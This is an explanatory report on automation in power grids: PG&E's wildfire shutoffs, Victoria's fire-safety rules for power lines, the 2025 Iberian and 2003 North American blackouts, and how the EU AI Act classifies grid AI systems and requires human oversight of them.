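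Planning for a shutoff starts days before the wind arrives. PG&E's *Public Safety Power Shutoff (PSPS) Report to the California Public Utilities Commission* (2026) sets out the minimum conditions for considering a shutoff on distribution lines.

| Condition | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Sustained wind | Above 19 mph |
| Relative humidity | Below 30% |
| Moisture in dead twigs | Below 9% |
| Moisture in larger dead branches | Below 12% |
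| Satellite index of green vegetation | Below 0.36 |
| Modelled probability of a catastrophic fire | Above 0.20 |

If an area meets these conditions, PG&E estimates the risk from its lines by multiplying three probabilities:

risk = P(outage) × P(ignition, given an outage) × P(catastrophic fire, given an ignition)

The first of these factors comes from machine-learning models trained on about 650,000 past outages. Known problems, such as a damaged pole or a dangerous tree, raise the score. A circuit can qualify for a shutoff if its score is too high or if simulated fires spread faster than 0.375 mph with flames over ten feet. The simulations matter because the outage model cannot easily predict when a balloon or an animal will hit a line in good condition. Severe conditions must also cover more than 140 map cells of 0.7 square kilometres each.

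Another tool divides the expected harm from a fire by the expected harm from the outage, and a ratio above one supports a shutoff. The Meteorologist-in-Charge summarises the forecasts for an Officer-in-Charge, who decides whether to cut power. The meteorologist may recommend a shutoff even when the ratio is below one, because the tool simulates only the first eight hours of a fire and can understate the damage. This process is at about level 4, since the software proposes which lines to cut and a person decides.

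In July 2026, the forecast changed quickly. On the evening of Monday the 13th, PG&E's models showed dangerous winds, and the officer approved the shutoff at 12:30 on Wednesday. The shutoff cut power to 5,186 customers in eight counties. The first all-clear came at 6:47 the next morning, and restoring power took an average of 3.6 hours after the all-clear. Gusts had reached 55 mph, but crews inspecting the lines found no damage or hazards.

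The shutoff may still have been necessary, because a branch that blows against a dead wire and falls clear may leave no trace. Over seven years, crews found 1,442 cases of damage or hazards after 31 shutoffs, according to PG&E's *Annual Implementation Report for 2025 Wildfire Mitigation Plan* (2026). Not all of them would have started a fire. PG&E estimates that shutoffs reduce the risk of catastrophic fire in extreme weather by 95%, but such an estimate depends heavily on the company's own models.

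### What the regulator demands

The California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates PG&E, lets the utility cut power without approving each shutoff in advance, but requires it to report on its preparations before the season and to give warnings as a shutoff approaches. Emergency services and other public safety partners should get notice 48 to 72 hours ahead, and all customers 24 to 48 hours ahead and again one to four hours ahead. In July 2026, PG&E did not give the earliest notices on time because the forecast changed too late, and 16 of the customers it cut off received no warning.

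After a shutoff, the utility must report the forecast and actual weather for each circuit, the alternatives it considered, and why it judged that the benefits outweighed the risks. A company officer must verify the report. The utility must file corrections and further details by 1 March of the following year. PG&E's *2025 Public Safety Power Shutoff Post-Season Report* (2026), for instance, corrects the number of customers cut off in one January shutoff from 583 to 579, because the company had included customers who had temporary generators.

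Fast-trip outages come without warning, so the commission relies on monthly reports. PG&E's *EPSS Monthly Outages Report* (2026) lists what the utility must report, including the cause and duration of each outage and how many schools, hospitals and medically vulnerable customers lost power. The commission also asks what the utility did to restore power within 60 minutes. PG&E replies that its 60-minute target was for responding to an outage, not for restoring power.

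### Fewer fires and more outages

PG&E's lines caused 57 reportable ignitions in California's high fire-threat districts in 2025, the fewest since the company's records began in 2015. That was about 58%, or nearly 80 ignitions, below the annual average for 2019–2021. PG&E attributes the fall mainly to the fast-trip settings and planned shutoffs. It says that on lines with the settings, the ignition rate in dangerous weather is 69% lower than in 2018–2020.

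The settings probably explain much of the drop in ignitions, but perhaps not all of it. Weather-adjusted ignition rates had been falling since 2017, four years before the first fast-trip tests. PG&E also trimmed trees, buried lines and insulated wires. Mild weather is a less convincing explanation for the 2025 results. Patti Poppe, the company's chief executive, told investors that California had had its second-largest number of fires over ten acres since 2017 (MarketBeat, *Pacific Gas & Electric Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2025).

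Wildfire prevention has made customers' power less reliable. Excluding the worst days, the average PG&E customer's time without electricity rose from 96 minutes in 2015 to 276 in 2024, before falling to 224 in 2025. Even the 2025 figure puts PG&E in the worst quarter of American utilities. Filsinger Energy Partners attribute the rise partly to these programmes and partly to PG&E moving money from reliability projects to fire prevention.

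Customers affected by fast-trip outages in 2025 waited an average of 137 minutes for power to return. Crews could not find a cause for 32% of these outages. PG&E has shortened fast-trip outages by dividing lines into smaller sections, which also means that fewer customers lose power. It has tested giving crews updated weather information so that they can try restoring power without an inspection if, for example, rain has reduced the danger. Crews restored power this way 11 times in 2025, and in two of those cases it was back within five minutes.

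The settings may also have made poor maintenance less visible. Outages from failed distribution poles rose from 823 in 2020 to 2,903 in 2025, while ignitions from failed poles fell from 80 in 2018 to six in 2025. Filsinger Energy Partners are still investigating why. If the relays are preventing the fires, this would be another example of automation hiding a fault, as Bainbridge described.

### Customers who need electricity for medical equipment

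The July 2026 shutoff affected 151 customers in Medical Baseline, a programme for households that need electricity for medical reasons. A planned shutoff is usually longer than a fast-trip outage, but it gives these customers time to charge a battery or leave. Fast trips happen without warning, so someone on a ventilator at home has only the equipment already there.

PG&E supplied more than 2,100 portable and 1,600 permanent batteries in 2025 to customers at risk from both kinds of outage. During the July shutoff, a temporary generator let a wheelchair user with large animals stay at home. The commission's monthly list covers how many vulnerable customers lost power, but not what happened to them. Energy Safety (2024), the state office that reviews utilities' wildfire plans, approved PG&E's plan but told the company to better evaluate how the fast-trip settings affect safety.

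PG&E's tool for comparing the risks of fires and shutoffs has a similar weakness. It estimates deaths from an outage by multiplying customer-minutes without power by a death rate from past blackouts. The tool gives vulnerable customers extra weight in its reliability and financial scores, but apparently not in its estimate of deaths. If so, an hour without power adds the same amount to that estimate for a ventilator user as for a healthy neighbour.

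The tool also measures environmental harm narrowly. It scores a wildfire by the people and buildings in its path, with no separate value for forest, wildlife or smoke. In 2024, a fire that PG&E's equipment was suspected of starting burned 19,195 acres but injured no one and destroyed no buildings, so a fire like it would score very low. Environmental impact has changed the level of automation on these lines mostly because wildfires also kill people and destroy towns.

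### Victoria's rules

Failed electrical equipment started five of the 11 major fires in Victoria on 7 February 2009. According to the Bushfire and Natural Hazards CRC, the Royal Commission recommended that utilities turn off reclosing, which automatically restores power after a fault, on single-wire rural lines like the one at Kilmore East for the six most dangerous weeks of every fire season. On the larger 22,000-volt lines, it recommended that they allow only one reclosing attempt on days when the authorities ban all outdoor fires.

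The difference was largely practical, because operators could change the settings on most of the larger lines remotely but had to send a worker to each of the more than 1,000 old mechanical reclosers on single-wire lines. The state's programme later installed more than 1,700 new reclosers, according to the Victorian Government's *Powerline Bushfire Safety Program*.

Victoria also required utilities to install rapid earth fault current limiters, which make faults less dangerous without immediately cutting customers' power. When one of a line's three wires has a fault to the ground, the device, located at a substation, detects it and quickly lowers the voltage on that wire. A circuit breaker cuts off the line only if the fault persists.

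Energy Safe Victoria, the state's safety regulator, gives the legal standard in *REFCL Operations* (2024). For a low-resistance fault, the voltage must fall to 1,900 volts within 85 milliseconds, 750 volts within half a second and 250 volts within two seconds. For a high-resistance fault, it must fall to 250 volts within two seconds, and in tests the current must stay at or below half an ampere. The standard applies to 45 substations serving the areas where a fire would do the most damage.

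According to Energy Safe Victoria's *Rapid Earth Fault Current Limiter (REFCL) reports*, tests suggested that the limiters would reduce the risk of ignition by 48–60%, and a review in 2020 found that they were meeting this expectation. The regulator postponed a further review because mild summers had produced too little data. The limiters protect only lines with several wires, so one would not have prevented the fire at Kilmore East. The relevant protection there is the rule on reclosing.

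The regulator, Energy Safe Victoria, expects utilities to set their limiters to the highest sensitivity on total fire ban days and when a fire-danger index exceeds 30. Utilities may lower the sensitivity in quieter weather, because sensitive settings can make a fault harder to find and lengthen the outage. Some utilities argued that vulnerable customers also need a reliable supply to stay safe. The regulator agreed, but told the utilities to install better fault-finding equipment rather than rely on switching off the limiters.

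California's regulator lets PG&E choose its thresholds and then asks it to justify the results, whereas Victoria specifies in law how the machine must perform. Victoria's approach makes a failure easier to identify, but a standard in volts and milliseconds would be little help in deciding whether tomorrow's wind justifies a shutoff.

### Who pays for a fire and who pays for an outage

Under a California doctrine called inverse condemnation, a utility may have to pay for property its equipment burned even if the utility was not negligent. PG&E entered bankruptcy in 2019 because of claims from the 2017 and 2018 fires. Customers who lose power in a shutoff have much less recourse. In 2023, the California Supreme Court blocked a lawsuit over PG&E's 2019 shutoffs because the suit would have interfered with the regulator's authority.

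This gives the company a financial reason to cut power more often than would be best for everyone. Suppose a fire would cost F, an outage would cost customers H, and the probability of a fire without a shutoff is p. If money were the only consideration, a shutoff would be worthwhile when p exceeds H/F. But a company that pays for the whole fire and only a share s of the outage gains from a shutoff whenever p exceeds sH/F. If a fire costs $1 billion and an outage costs $2 million, society's threshold is 1 in 500. If the company pays a tenth of the outage cost, its threshold is 1 in 5,000.

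The same incentive existed in Victoria. In a document on reclosing, SP AusNet acknowledged that pumps and communications need reliable power in fire weather, but warned that if a fire started with reclosing left on, "defence of the situation would be difficult". Utilities elsewhere can reasonably conclude that a decision against a shutoff would also be hard to defend if a fire started.

Some evidence supports the objection that utilities cut power too readily. PG&E calculates its own risk ratio, and the exception it describes allows more shutoffs than the ratio supports. But PG&E also has reasons to limit shutoffs. In July 2026, it used other measures to keep the power on for about 22,800 customers who would otherwise have lost it, more than four times as many as it cut off. Reducing utilities' liability for fires could bring back the opposite problem, with utilities saving on maintenance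 while other people bear the risk. It would be better to make the utility bear more of the outage cost and have someone independent check the risk estimates.

### Why people still decide on planned shutoffs

A relay has to cut the power before an arc ignites the grass, which leaves no time for a person to approve it. The relay only has to compare the measured current with a fixed limit. If it cuts the power unnecessarily, most customers lose electricity for a couple of hours, but the harm can be serious for those who depend on it. People still decide when to turn the settings on and when to restore the line.

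A planned shutoff allows time for judgement, and it cuts power to whole communities to prevent a fire that may never start. The July 2026 winds blew from the ocean, a pattern that rarely meets PG&E's thresholds, so the meteorologists had to judge whether the models were accurate in unusual weather. An officer can ask whether generators or a different switching plan would keep more customers connected, and can answer to the regulator for the choice. The decision may also involve risks that the fire score leaves out, since people in the path of a fire need power to pump water and to receive evacuation warnings by phone.

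## The Iberian blackout of April 2025

Mainland Spain and Portugal lost their entire electricity supply at 12:33 on 28 April 2025. The operators in the control room had about a minute to decide what to do, whereas PG&E's officers have days to decide on a planned shutoff. More than 50 million people lost power, in parts of Spain for as long as 16 hours, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, an account of the official investigation.

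The failure began on the transmission network, the high-voltage lines that carry electricity across regions and countries. Most customers are connected instead to the distribution network, where automatic switches cut many of them off in an emergency to save the rest of the system.

A panel of 49 experts from European grid operators and regulators investigated the blackout. ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, published the panel's briefing, *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), which describes it as the first European blackout caused by excessive voltage.

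### Frequency and voltage

Grid operators have to keep two quantities steady. The first is frequency, which is 50 cycles a second throughout continental Europe and depends on the balance between generation and consumption. If a power station fails, the heavy rotors of the others supply the missing energy from their own motion and slow down, so the frequency falls. Automatic controls then raise the output of other plants within about 30 seconds. Operators make the slower adjustments, such as starting another plant.

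The second quantity, voltage, varies from place to place. It depends largely on reactive power, energy that flows back and forth between equipment in every cycle without doing useful work. A lightly loaded line produces more reactive power than it absorbs, which raises the voltage, while a heavily loaded line does the opposite. To keep the voltage down, plants or other equipment must absorb the surplus. A shunt reactor, a large coil, absorbs a roughly fixed amount when an operator connects it.

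*Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (Gouverneur, 2025) divides the voltage controls into manual and automatic. Transformers fall partly into both groups, because some adjust themselves after a deliberate delay (Bialek, 2026).

| Voltage control | How it worked in Spain | What happened on 28 April |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, coal, gas and large hydroelectric plants | Automatic, absorbing more as the voltage rises | Several absorbed less than the rules required |
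| Wind and solar plants | Automatic, but in fixed proportion to their output | Absorbed less as their output fell |
| Shunt reactors | Manual | About 58% of capacity was in use at 12:32 |
| Switching lines in and out | Manual | Operators had connected ten lines since 11:08, which raised the voltage |
| Transformer settings | Manual, or automatic with a delay | Some probably lagged behind the rise |

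The rule for wind and solar plants made matters worse because it tied the reactive power they absorbed to their output, not to the grid's voltage. Under this rule, a solar plant that absorbs 20 units of reactive power at full output absorbs only 10 at half output, even if the voltage is rising and the grid needs it to absorb 30. According to the Government of Spain's *Non-confidential version of the report of the committee* (2025), these plants had for years been technically able to respond to voltage, but the rules neither required nor allowed it.

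### The half-hour before the collapse

Red Eléctrica, which operates Spain's transmission network, had scheduled ten large plants to control voltage that day. One in the south broke down the evening before. Red Eléctrica replaced it overnight, but concluded in the morning that it did not need a replacement for the rest of the day. The voltage began to vary noticeably at about 10:30.

At 12:03, power and voltage started to swing across the peninsula about 0.6 times a second. Such oscillations can grow until they split a grid apart. This one lasted nearly five minutes, and at the worst points the voltage on the 400 kV network swung by more than 30 kV. Red Eléctrica's *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025) traces it to a probable control fault at one solar plant in the province of Badajoz. A slower oscillation, of a type well known across Europe,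 followed at 12:19 and lasted more than three minutes.

The operators followed a protocol agreed with their French counterparts. They connected more lines to tie the network together, reduced exports and set the direct-current link to France to a constant 1,000 megawatts (MW). These measures stopped the oscillations. But the extra lines and the lower exports left each line carrying less power, which pushed the voltage up.

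The oscillations had pulled the voltage too low, so the operators also disconnected eight reactors between 12:04 and 12:24. When the voltage rose again, they connected five between 12:26 and 12:28. By 12:30 the voltage was falling and stood at 410–420 kV, below Spain's upper limit of 435 kV.

The operators had also looked for another plant in the south that could control voltage automatically. The fastest one available, a gas plant, needed an hour and a half to start. At 12:26 they confirmed that it would run from 14:00.

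### From rising voltage to collapse

At 12:32:00 the voltage began to rise again, this time across the whole network. Large wind and solar plants were reducing their output by about 500 MW, so they absorbed less reactive power. Many small generators, including rooftop solar panels, also reduced their output or disconnected. At the Olmedilla substation, the voltage rose from 413 to 428 kV in 57 seconds.

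| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltage starts to rise steadily |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, removing 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Plants in Badajoz disconnect (727 MW) |
| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces start to disconnect (928 MW) |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:20 | Automatic load shedding begins |
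| 12:33:21 | The last alternating-current lines to France open |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link stops and the system collapses |

Each plant that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more plants disconnected. The plants' protective devices were meant to protect their own equipment, but many had settings that did not fit the needs of the grid. The panel found that some devices disconnected plants at lower voltages than the rules allowed, and some did so instantly instead of waiting for a brief peak to pass.

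When the transformer at Granada disconnected, the voltage on the transmission side was only 417.9 kV, below the 440 kV at which Spanish rules require generators to stay connected for at least an hour. Red Eléctrica infers that the transformer was still set for the low voltages of a few minutes earlier, so the voltage on the plant's side became too high.

The operators had 57 seconds between the start of the voltage rise and the first large disconnection, in Granada, and about 20 more before the cascade was beyond control. A few minutes earlier, they had taken roughly two minutes to connect five reactors. At that pace, an operator who reacted instantly might have connected two more before the Granada disconnection. The panel concluded that the operators could not have connected the remaining reactors in time.

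The event was too fast even for the official scale for grid incidents, which counts a voltage violation only after 30 seconds. *Informe final sobre el apagón*, a blog post by gruizlegal (2026), reproduces the panel's finding that the voltage in Spain was more than 10% too high for only 16 seconds.

The panel recommends automatic control of the reactors, and its simulations suggest that a larger reserve of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. The controllers' settings would matter as much as the automation. A controller at Olmedilla set to act only at 435 kV would not yet have acted when the Granada transformer disconnected. The panel also wants Spain to keep to the usual European limit of 420 kV, which would give both machines and people an earlier signal.

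### Automatic load shedding

Load shedding means disconnecting some customers so that the rest keep their power. If a grid loses 10% of its generation and nothing can replace it quickly, disconnecting 10% of the demand restores the balance. Relays in substations measure the grid's frequency and open switches to disconnect customers when it falls below a set value. This automation is at about level 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, with no human involved in the decision to disconnect.

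European rules make each transmission operator design the plan, with at least six steps between 49 and 48 cycles a second (Hz). Distribution companies then set the relays on their own feeders. People therefore decide beforehand whom to cut off and in what order, and can leave out a feeder that serves a hospital.

As grid frequency falls, Spain first disconnects the pumps that move water uphill to store energy, at 49.5 and 49.3 Hz. Factories connected to the transmission network and ordinary customers follow at 49.0, 48.8, 48.6, 48.4, 48.2 and 48.0 Hz. On 28 April the frequency passed these last six thresholds in 1.44 seconds, too little time for an operator to read even one request for approval.

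The relays disconnected more than 2,000 MW of pumps and about 1,400 MW of large consumers, as well as an unknown number of ordinary customers. According to the panel, the load shedding worked as designed. It failed to save the system because its designers had planned for a shortage of generation, but high voltage had caused this shortage. Disconnecting customers reduced the load on the lines, which raised the voltage and caused more generators to disconnect.

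Two other automatic systems added to the shortage. One cut off feeders, which also removed any solar power their customers were supplying. The other, the direct-current link to France, was still on the constant setting that had helped against the oscillations, so it kept exporting 1,000 MW while Spain was running out of power.

The final report contradicts observers who blamed the blackout on a lack of inertia, the energy stored in heavy rotors that slows a fall in frequency. According to passages quoted in *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout*, by the British energy research centre UKERC, even much higher inertia would not have kept the peninsula in step with the rest of Europe.

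The automatic disconnection from France did keep the collapse from spreading, and it left a live grid next door from which to restart. Operators then had to restore supply slowly, building up small areas and joining them together. Several attempts to start regions from their own power stations failed, and phone systems broke down at distribution companies and generators. Spain's competition and energy regulator, the CNMC, later warned that nobody had ever fully tested the restoration process (González (2026), in *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures*). This is Bainbridge's problem on a national scale, because operators need the skill of restarting a grid only when the whole system has failed.

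### Who was responsible

The panel did not assign liability, and the parties disagree. Red Eléctrica mainly blames the generators. It argues that conventional plants did not absorb the reactive power they were obliged to, and that other plants disconnected while the grid's voltage was within limits. It adds on its website that reactors cannot replace the continuous control that conventional plants should provide (Red Eléctrica, 2025).

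Red Eléctrica also counts 12 failures on a grid designed to survive one, or in some cases two. Most of the later failures were consequences of the same rise in voltage, whereas grid planners guard against independent failures, so the count makes the blackout look more like bad luck than it was.

The large utilities blame Red Eléctrica. Marina Serrano, who heads their association, says Red Eléctrica ran the system that day with the year's lowest level of synchronous generation, which is power from plants whose heavy rotors turn in step with the grid. She also says it ignored repeated warnings about voltage (Bolsamania's *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón* (2026)).

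The government's committee blamed insufficient voltage control, the oscillations and "apparently improper" disconnections, according to Industrial News' *Iberia blackout caused by ‘overvoltage’ and ‘chain reaction’ says Spain*. The authorities also share the blame, because Red Eléctrica was still waiting for approval of rules it had proposed, which would make all capable plants control voltage and penalise those that did not.

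These accusations can all be true. Red Eléctrica was the only party that could see the whole network and order more plants to run, so it was best able to prevent the blackout. But it relied on generators that lost nothing if they failed to deliver. pv magazine reports that its operators also had no live display of the gap between the reactive power the system needed and what generators were supplying.

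The CNMC is now deciding on penalties. It expects to close about fifty cases in March 2027 and has left Red Eléctrica's until last (Qué!'s *Las multas de la CNMC por el gran apagón eléctrico* (2026)). Only three cases, against Redeia (Red Eléctrica's parent company), Iberdrola and ANAT, concern "very serious" infringements, according to El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026). The first proposed fines, from December 2026, are for minor infringements, with a maximum of €600,000 (Qué!'s *La CNMC prepara las primeras multas por el apagón* (2026)).

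Customers are already paying for the blackout through their electricity bills, to which the regulator added the €38.7 million cost of restoring the supply, according to Público's *La CNMC fija el coste de reposición posapagón en 38,7 millones* (2026). That is less than a euro per person, but the people paying it had the least power to prevent the blackout.

### Changes to voltage control

On 12 June 2025, Spain changed its operating rules so that wind and solar plants could help control voltage (PV Tech's *Over-voltage triggered Iberian blackout*). Red Eléctrica has since begun authorising individual plants to do so. This is probably the most useful change so far, because it lets plants that had made the voltage less stable help steady it, and many of them are in the south, where few conventional plants were running.

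Red Eléctrica has also relied heavily on gas plants to stabilise the grid, which costs money and adds emissions. In November 2026 the regulator, the CNMC, cut the company's incentive payment for 2025 by 84%, citing this use of gas and errors in its forecasts (Economía Digital's *La CNMC castiga a Red Eléctrica por disparar el uso de gas* (2026)). Some penalty is reasonable, because an operator that bears none of the cost has an incentive to run too many gas plants. But a large penalty for caution could push the company back towards the small safety margins of April 2025.

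The panel's other recommendations, all voluntary, include checking generators' protection settings, covering fast voltage changes in the emergency plans and testing restarts every three years.

### North America in August 2003

The blackout that hit Ontario and eight American states on 14 August 2003 also cut off about 50 million people, but it developed slowly enough that operators could have stopped it. It began in northern Ohio, in the area served by the utility FirstEnergy. At 14:14 the alarm software in the company's control room stopped working without warning, and the operators took the lack of alarms to mean that nothing was wrong.

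Between 15:05 and 15:41, three major transmission lines sagged into trees and disconnected. Each failure put more load on the remaining lines. Neighbouring grid operators phoned about the problems, but FirstEnergy's staff trusted their screens. The company's computer staff knew that servers had failed but did not tell the operators what this meant for the alarms.

The regional coordinator could not help much either. An analyst there had turned off the automatic trigger of a program that checks the state of the grid, fixed a fault in the program and gone to lunch without turning the trigger back on. The program was not fully working again until 16:04. Two minutes later, another major line disconnected, and the failure spread across the region in about seven minutes.

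The joint American and Canadian task force that investigated the blackout found that cutting off about 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron before that last line failed could have prevented it. The operators had an hour from the first of the three line failures and could have done this by hand in minutes, but they did not know that they needed to.

Both blackouts involved missing automation, badly set automation and uninformed people, but to different degrees. Ohio had no automatic system to shed load when the voltage around Cleveland fell too low, and the relay that disconnected the last line had responded to a heavy load as if it were a short circuit. Working alarms would probably still have been enough, because the operators had time to act on them. In Spain, even a perfect alarm at 12:32 would have given the operators less than a minute, so they needed automatic voltage control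 already in place and protective devices that kept plants connected.

Better information could have helped Spain's grid operators only if it had come earlier in the day. The gas plant they called on at 12:26 had been running until 9:00 that morning. If they had ordered it to restart by 11:00, half an hour after the voltage began to vary, it could have been on the grid by 12:30. Nobody knows whether one more plant would have been enough to prevent the blackout.

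## The European Union's test for high-risk AI

The devices that failed in Spain in April 2025 mostly followed fixed settings, as relays have done for decades. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, regulates only artificial intelligence, so it does not cover such devices. It bans a few uses of AI and places strict duties on those it classes as high-risk, but it places no duties on most AI systems.

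In electricity supply, a system counts as high-risk under the Act only if it meets three conditions, each of which excludes some systems that could kill people. It must be an AI system, and its provider (usually the company that develops it) must intend it as a safety component in running the supply. The European Commission, which drafts guidance on the Act, adds that the system must be for a company that its government has identified as critical.

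### What counts as AI

The Act's definition of AI, quoted in the Florence School of Regulation's *The AI Act in the electricity sector*, covers a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The important word is "infers". One of the Act's recitals, the explanatory notes before its articles, excludes from the definition systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people, such as protective relays.

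The Act's definition of AI covers more than machine learning. In July 2026 the EU added an annex of technology codes for the bodies that inspect AI systems, and the codes include expert systems and systems based on search and optimisation. This makes the restoration software on distribution lines a borderline case, because it follows fixed rules but also searches for a switching plan that will not overload the neighbouring feeder. A vendor that wants to avoid the Act's duties has a reason to emphasise the fixed rules. The Commission's guidance on the definition contains no complete list of systems, and each one has to be judged individually.

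### Two ways to be a safety component

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the definition of a safety component in July 2026. A component now qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure or malfunction endangers them. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published two months earlier, already treated these as separate ways to qualify.

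| | Safety purpose | Danger on failure |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does the provider intend the system to prevent or reduce a safety risk? | Would a failure endanger people or property? |
| Provider's control over the answer | High, because the provider defines the purpose | Lower, because the answer depends on how the system behaves |
| Main evidence | Instructions, technical documents, sales material | The system's architecture and the ways it can fail |
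| Example | A system that monitors gas concentrations and orders a shutdown | A system that saves fuel in a gas appliance but could cause carbon monoxide if it failed |

The failure route stops providers from avoiding the Act by calling a dangerous product a convenience. The European Commission counts missed detections, false alarms, late outputs and gradual loss of accuracy as failures if the danger is more than theoretical. Purely financial losses and minor drops in service do not count.

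For critical infrastructure, however, the draft nearly drops the failure route. Under its infrastructure chapter, a system counts as a safety component only if it performs one of six safety functions: detecting dangerous situations, detecting the need for maintenance, preventing harm, limiting it, mitigating its consequences, or supervising another safety system. For most of these, the system must directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity. A controller that the provider sells as a way to cut costs might therefore not count as a safety component, even if its failure could electrocute somebody.

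The Omnibus seems to close this gap. It added a rule that AI used solely for non-safety aspects of optimisation, automation or convenience is not a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The text does not limit this exception to consumer products or machines. Since the law takes precedence over the guidance, the final guidelines ought to restore dangerous failure as a ground for classing the grid's AI as a safety component.

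Recital 55 of the Act, reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, suggests the opposite. It describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that directly protect it but are "not necessary in order for the system to function". That description covers a fire alarm in a data centre but not a controller that balances the whole grid, because the grid would stop without it. Read strictly, the recital would weaken the case for regulating an AI system as the grid came to depend on it more, which the lawmakers are very unlikely to have wanted.

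### The electricity examples and their exclusions

The European Commission repeats the draft's examples for electricity on its help site for the AI Act.

| High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|
| Cameras, radar and drone controls that guard the site of an installation | Forecasts of electricity demand |
| Detection of anomalies in grid data to support decisions on load distribution, stability or shutdowns | Detection of anomalies in grid data for an operator to check, for example as a basis for later improvements |
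| | Warnings of a coming outage, which an operator can act on |
| | Forecasts of grid imbalances, for instance over 15 minutes |
| | Monitoring solely for cyberattacks |
| | Checks on photographs of newly installed meters |

The two examples of anomaly detection are hard to reconcile. In both, software finds something odd in the grid's data and a person decides what to do about it. The Commission excludes one from the high-risk list partly because the operator checks the output and the software only "exists to enrich the decision-making process". But it also states at the start of the same guidelines that human involvement has no effect on whether a use is on the list, so adding a person to approve the output does not make a system low-risk.

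The reasoning about outage warnings is also weak. According to the draft, a false warning doesn't cause an outage, and warnings are only one precaution among several. This overlooks the possibility that a system fails to give a warning, as the alarm software did in Ohio in 2003. An AI version of that software might well fall outside the draft's high-risk category.

The exclusion of imbalance forecasts is harder to judge. The Commission concedes that a bad forecast could mislead the market and affect the stability of the grid, but finds no direct link to harm. Operators and automatic reserves can prevent a bad forecast from leading to a blackout, and the test needs some limit of this kind because otherwise almost any software that a grid company uses would be high-risk.

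Because of the condition about critical companies, the same program can be high-risk at a utility that its government has identified as critical and not at another. Providers may not know which customers have been identified, because the guidelines do not require anyone to reveal it. The Commission suggests that providers can build to the high-risk standard anyway, or that critical utilities can demand it in their contracts. AI inside nuclear power plants is outside this category, except perhaps in the parts that deal with electricity.

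The guidelines are still a draft, according to the Commission's website. The consultation on them closed on 23 July 2026, and the Florence School of Regulation expected a final version by the end of the year. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) acknowledges that even the final version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority.

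### AI assistants for grid operators

The hardest systems to classify are assistants that recommend what an operator should do. RTE, which operates France's transmission network, has worked on them for years. Its researchers say that operators have to watch many screens and applications at once, and that adding an alarm for each new risk makes this worse. They propose a single display organised around the operator's tasks, with software that suggests actions and learns from how the operator responds.

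RTE also started a series of public competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network, in which programs operate a simulated grid and try to prevent overloads. One of their main tools is changing how lines connect inside a substation, which redirects power without paying a power station to change its output. The number of options makes this difficult. If eight lines, generators and loads meet at a substation and each can connect to either of two busbars (the metal bars that join them), there are 2⁷ = 128 distinct arrangements. Ten such substations have 128¹⁰, or about 10²¹, including unusable ones. Neither an operator nor a conventional program could compare them all, but a learned program can pick out a few worth checking.

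One of the competitions, in 2021, added a test of how well a program could predict its own failures. The program had to raise an alarm early enough for a human operator to step in. Each alarm used up some of the operator's limited attention, so a program that raised alarms constantly would leave none for when help was needed. This is a sensible answer to Bainbridge's worry about operators who have to take over without warning, although the operator in the competition was simulated and never got tired or distracted.

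AI4REALNET, an EU-funded research project, extends this work to railways and air traffic. It studies three arrangements: the AI advises and a person decides, the person and the AI learn from each other, or the AI controls the network under human supervision. These range roughly from level 4 to level 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

Control room operators in 2026 work mainly with conventional software that displays the state of the grid and calculates what would happen if a line failed. Machine learning is best established in forecasting demand and wind and solar output, while assistants that recommend which switches to operate still seem to be mostly in research and trials. Likewise, none of the AI systems for electricity in the Commission's examples operates a switch by itself.

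### A relay, an assistant and a learned controller

Suppose a critical utility uses a conventional relay, an AI assistant that suggests switching operations to a human operator, and a learned controller that switches by itself.

| | Conventional relay | AI assistant | Learned controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level of automation | About 7 | 4 or 5 | About 7 |
| Is it an AI system? | No | Yes | Yes |
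| Does it have a safety purpose? | Yes | Depends on the provider | Depends on the provider |
| Would failure endanger people? | Yes | Possibly, if the operator accepts bad advice | Yes, if it can close a switch |
| Is it high-risk? | No | Unclear | Probably |

The Act's test excludes the relay at the first question, so it doesn't take into account that the relay exists to prevent harm and can do a lot of harm by failing.

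The assistant could be classed as high-risk or not, depending on how its provider sells it. If it is sold as protection against overloads that could melt a line, it has a safety purpose and resembles the anomaly detector on the high-risk list. If it is sold as advice on cheaper ways to route power, it resembles the systems the draft excludes. The operator's approval should not affect the classification.

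The provider could also try to use the Act's filter, which exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk because, for example, it performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares for a human assessment. A complete switching plan seems to be more than preparation, because the operator only adds approval. Splitting the assistant into separate programs for forecasting, planning and switching would not help, since the Commission would assess them together.

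The learned controller is the clearest candidate for high-risk status. Even if its stated purpose is to restore power sooner, which is a service to customers rather than a safety function, it should qualify by the failure route under the amended law, because closing the wrong switch can kill somebody who is touching the wire. The provider might object that a relay would trip the breaker, and the draft does tell assessors to take backup systems into account. But the relay may act too late to save the person, or not at all if the current is too small.

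### What Article 14 demands of human oversight

High-risk systems have to meet requirements on risk management, data, documentation and record-keeping, and Article 14 adds human oversight. Under the consolidated text published by the European Commission, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people in charge of oversight must be able to:

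- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop it in a safe state.

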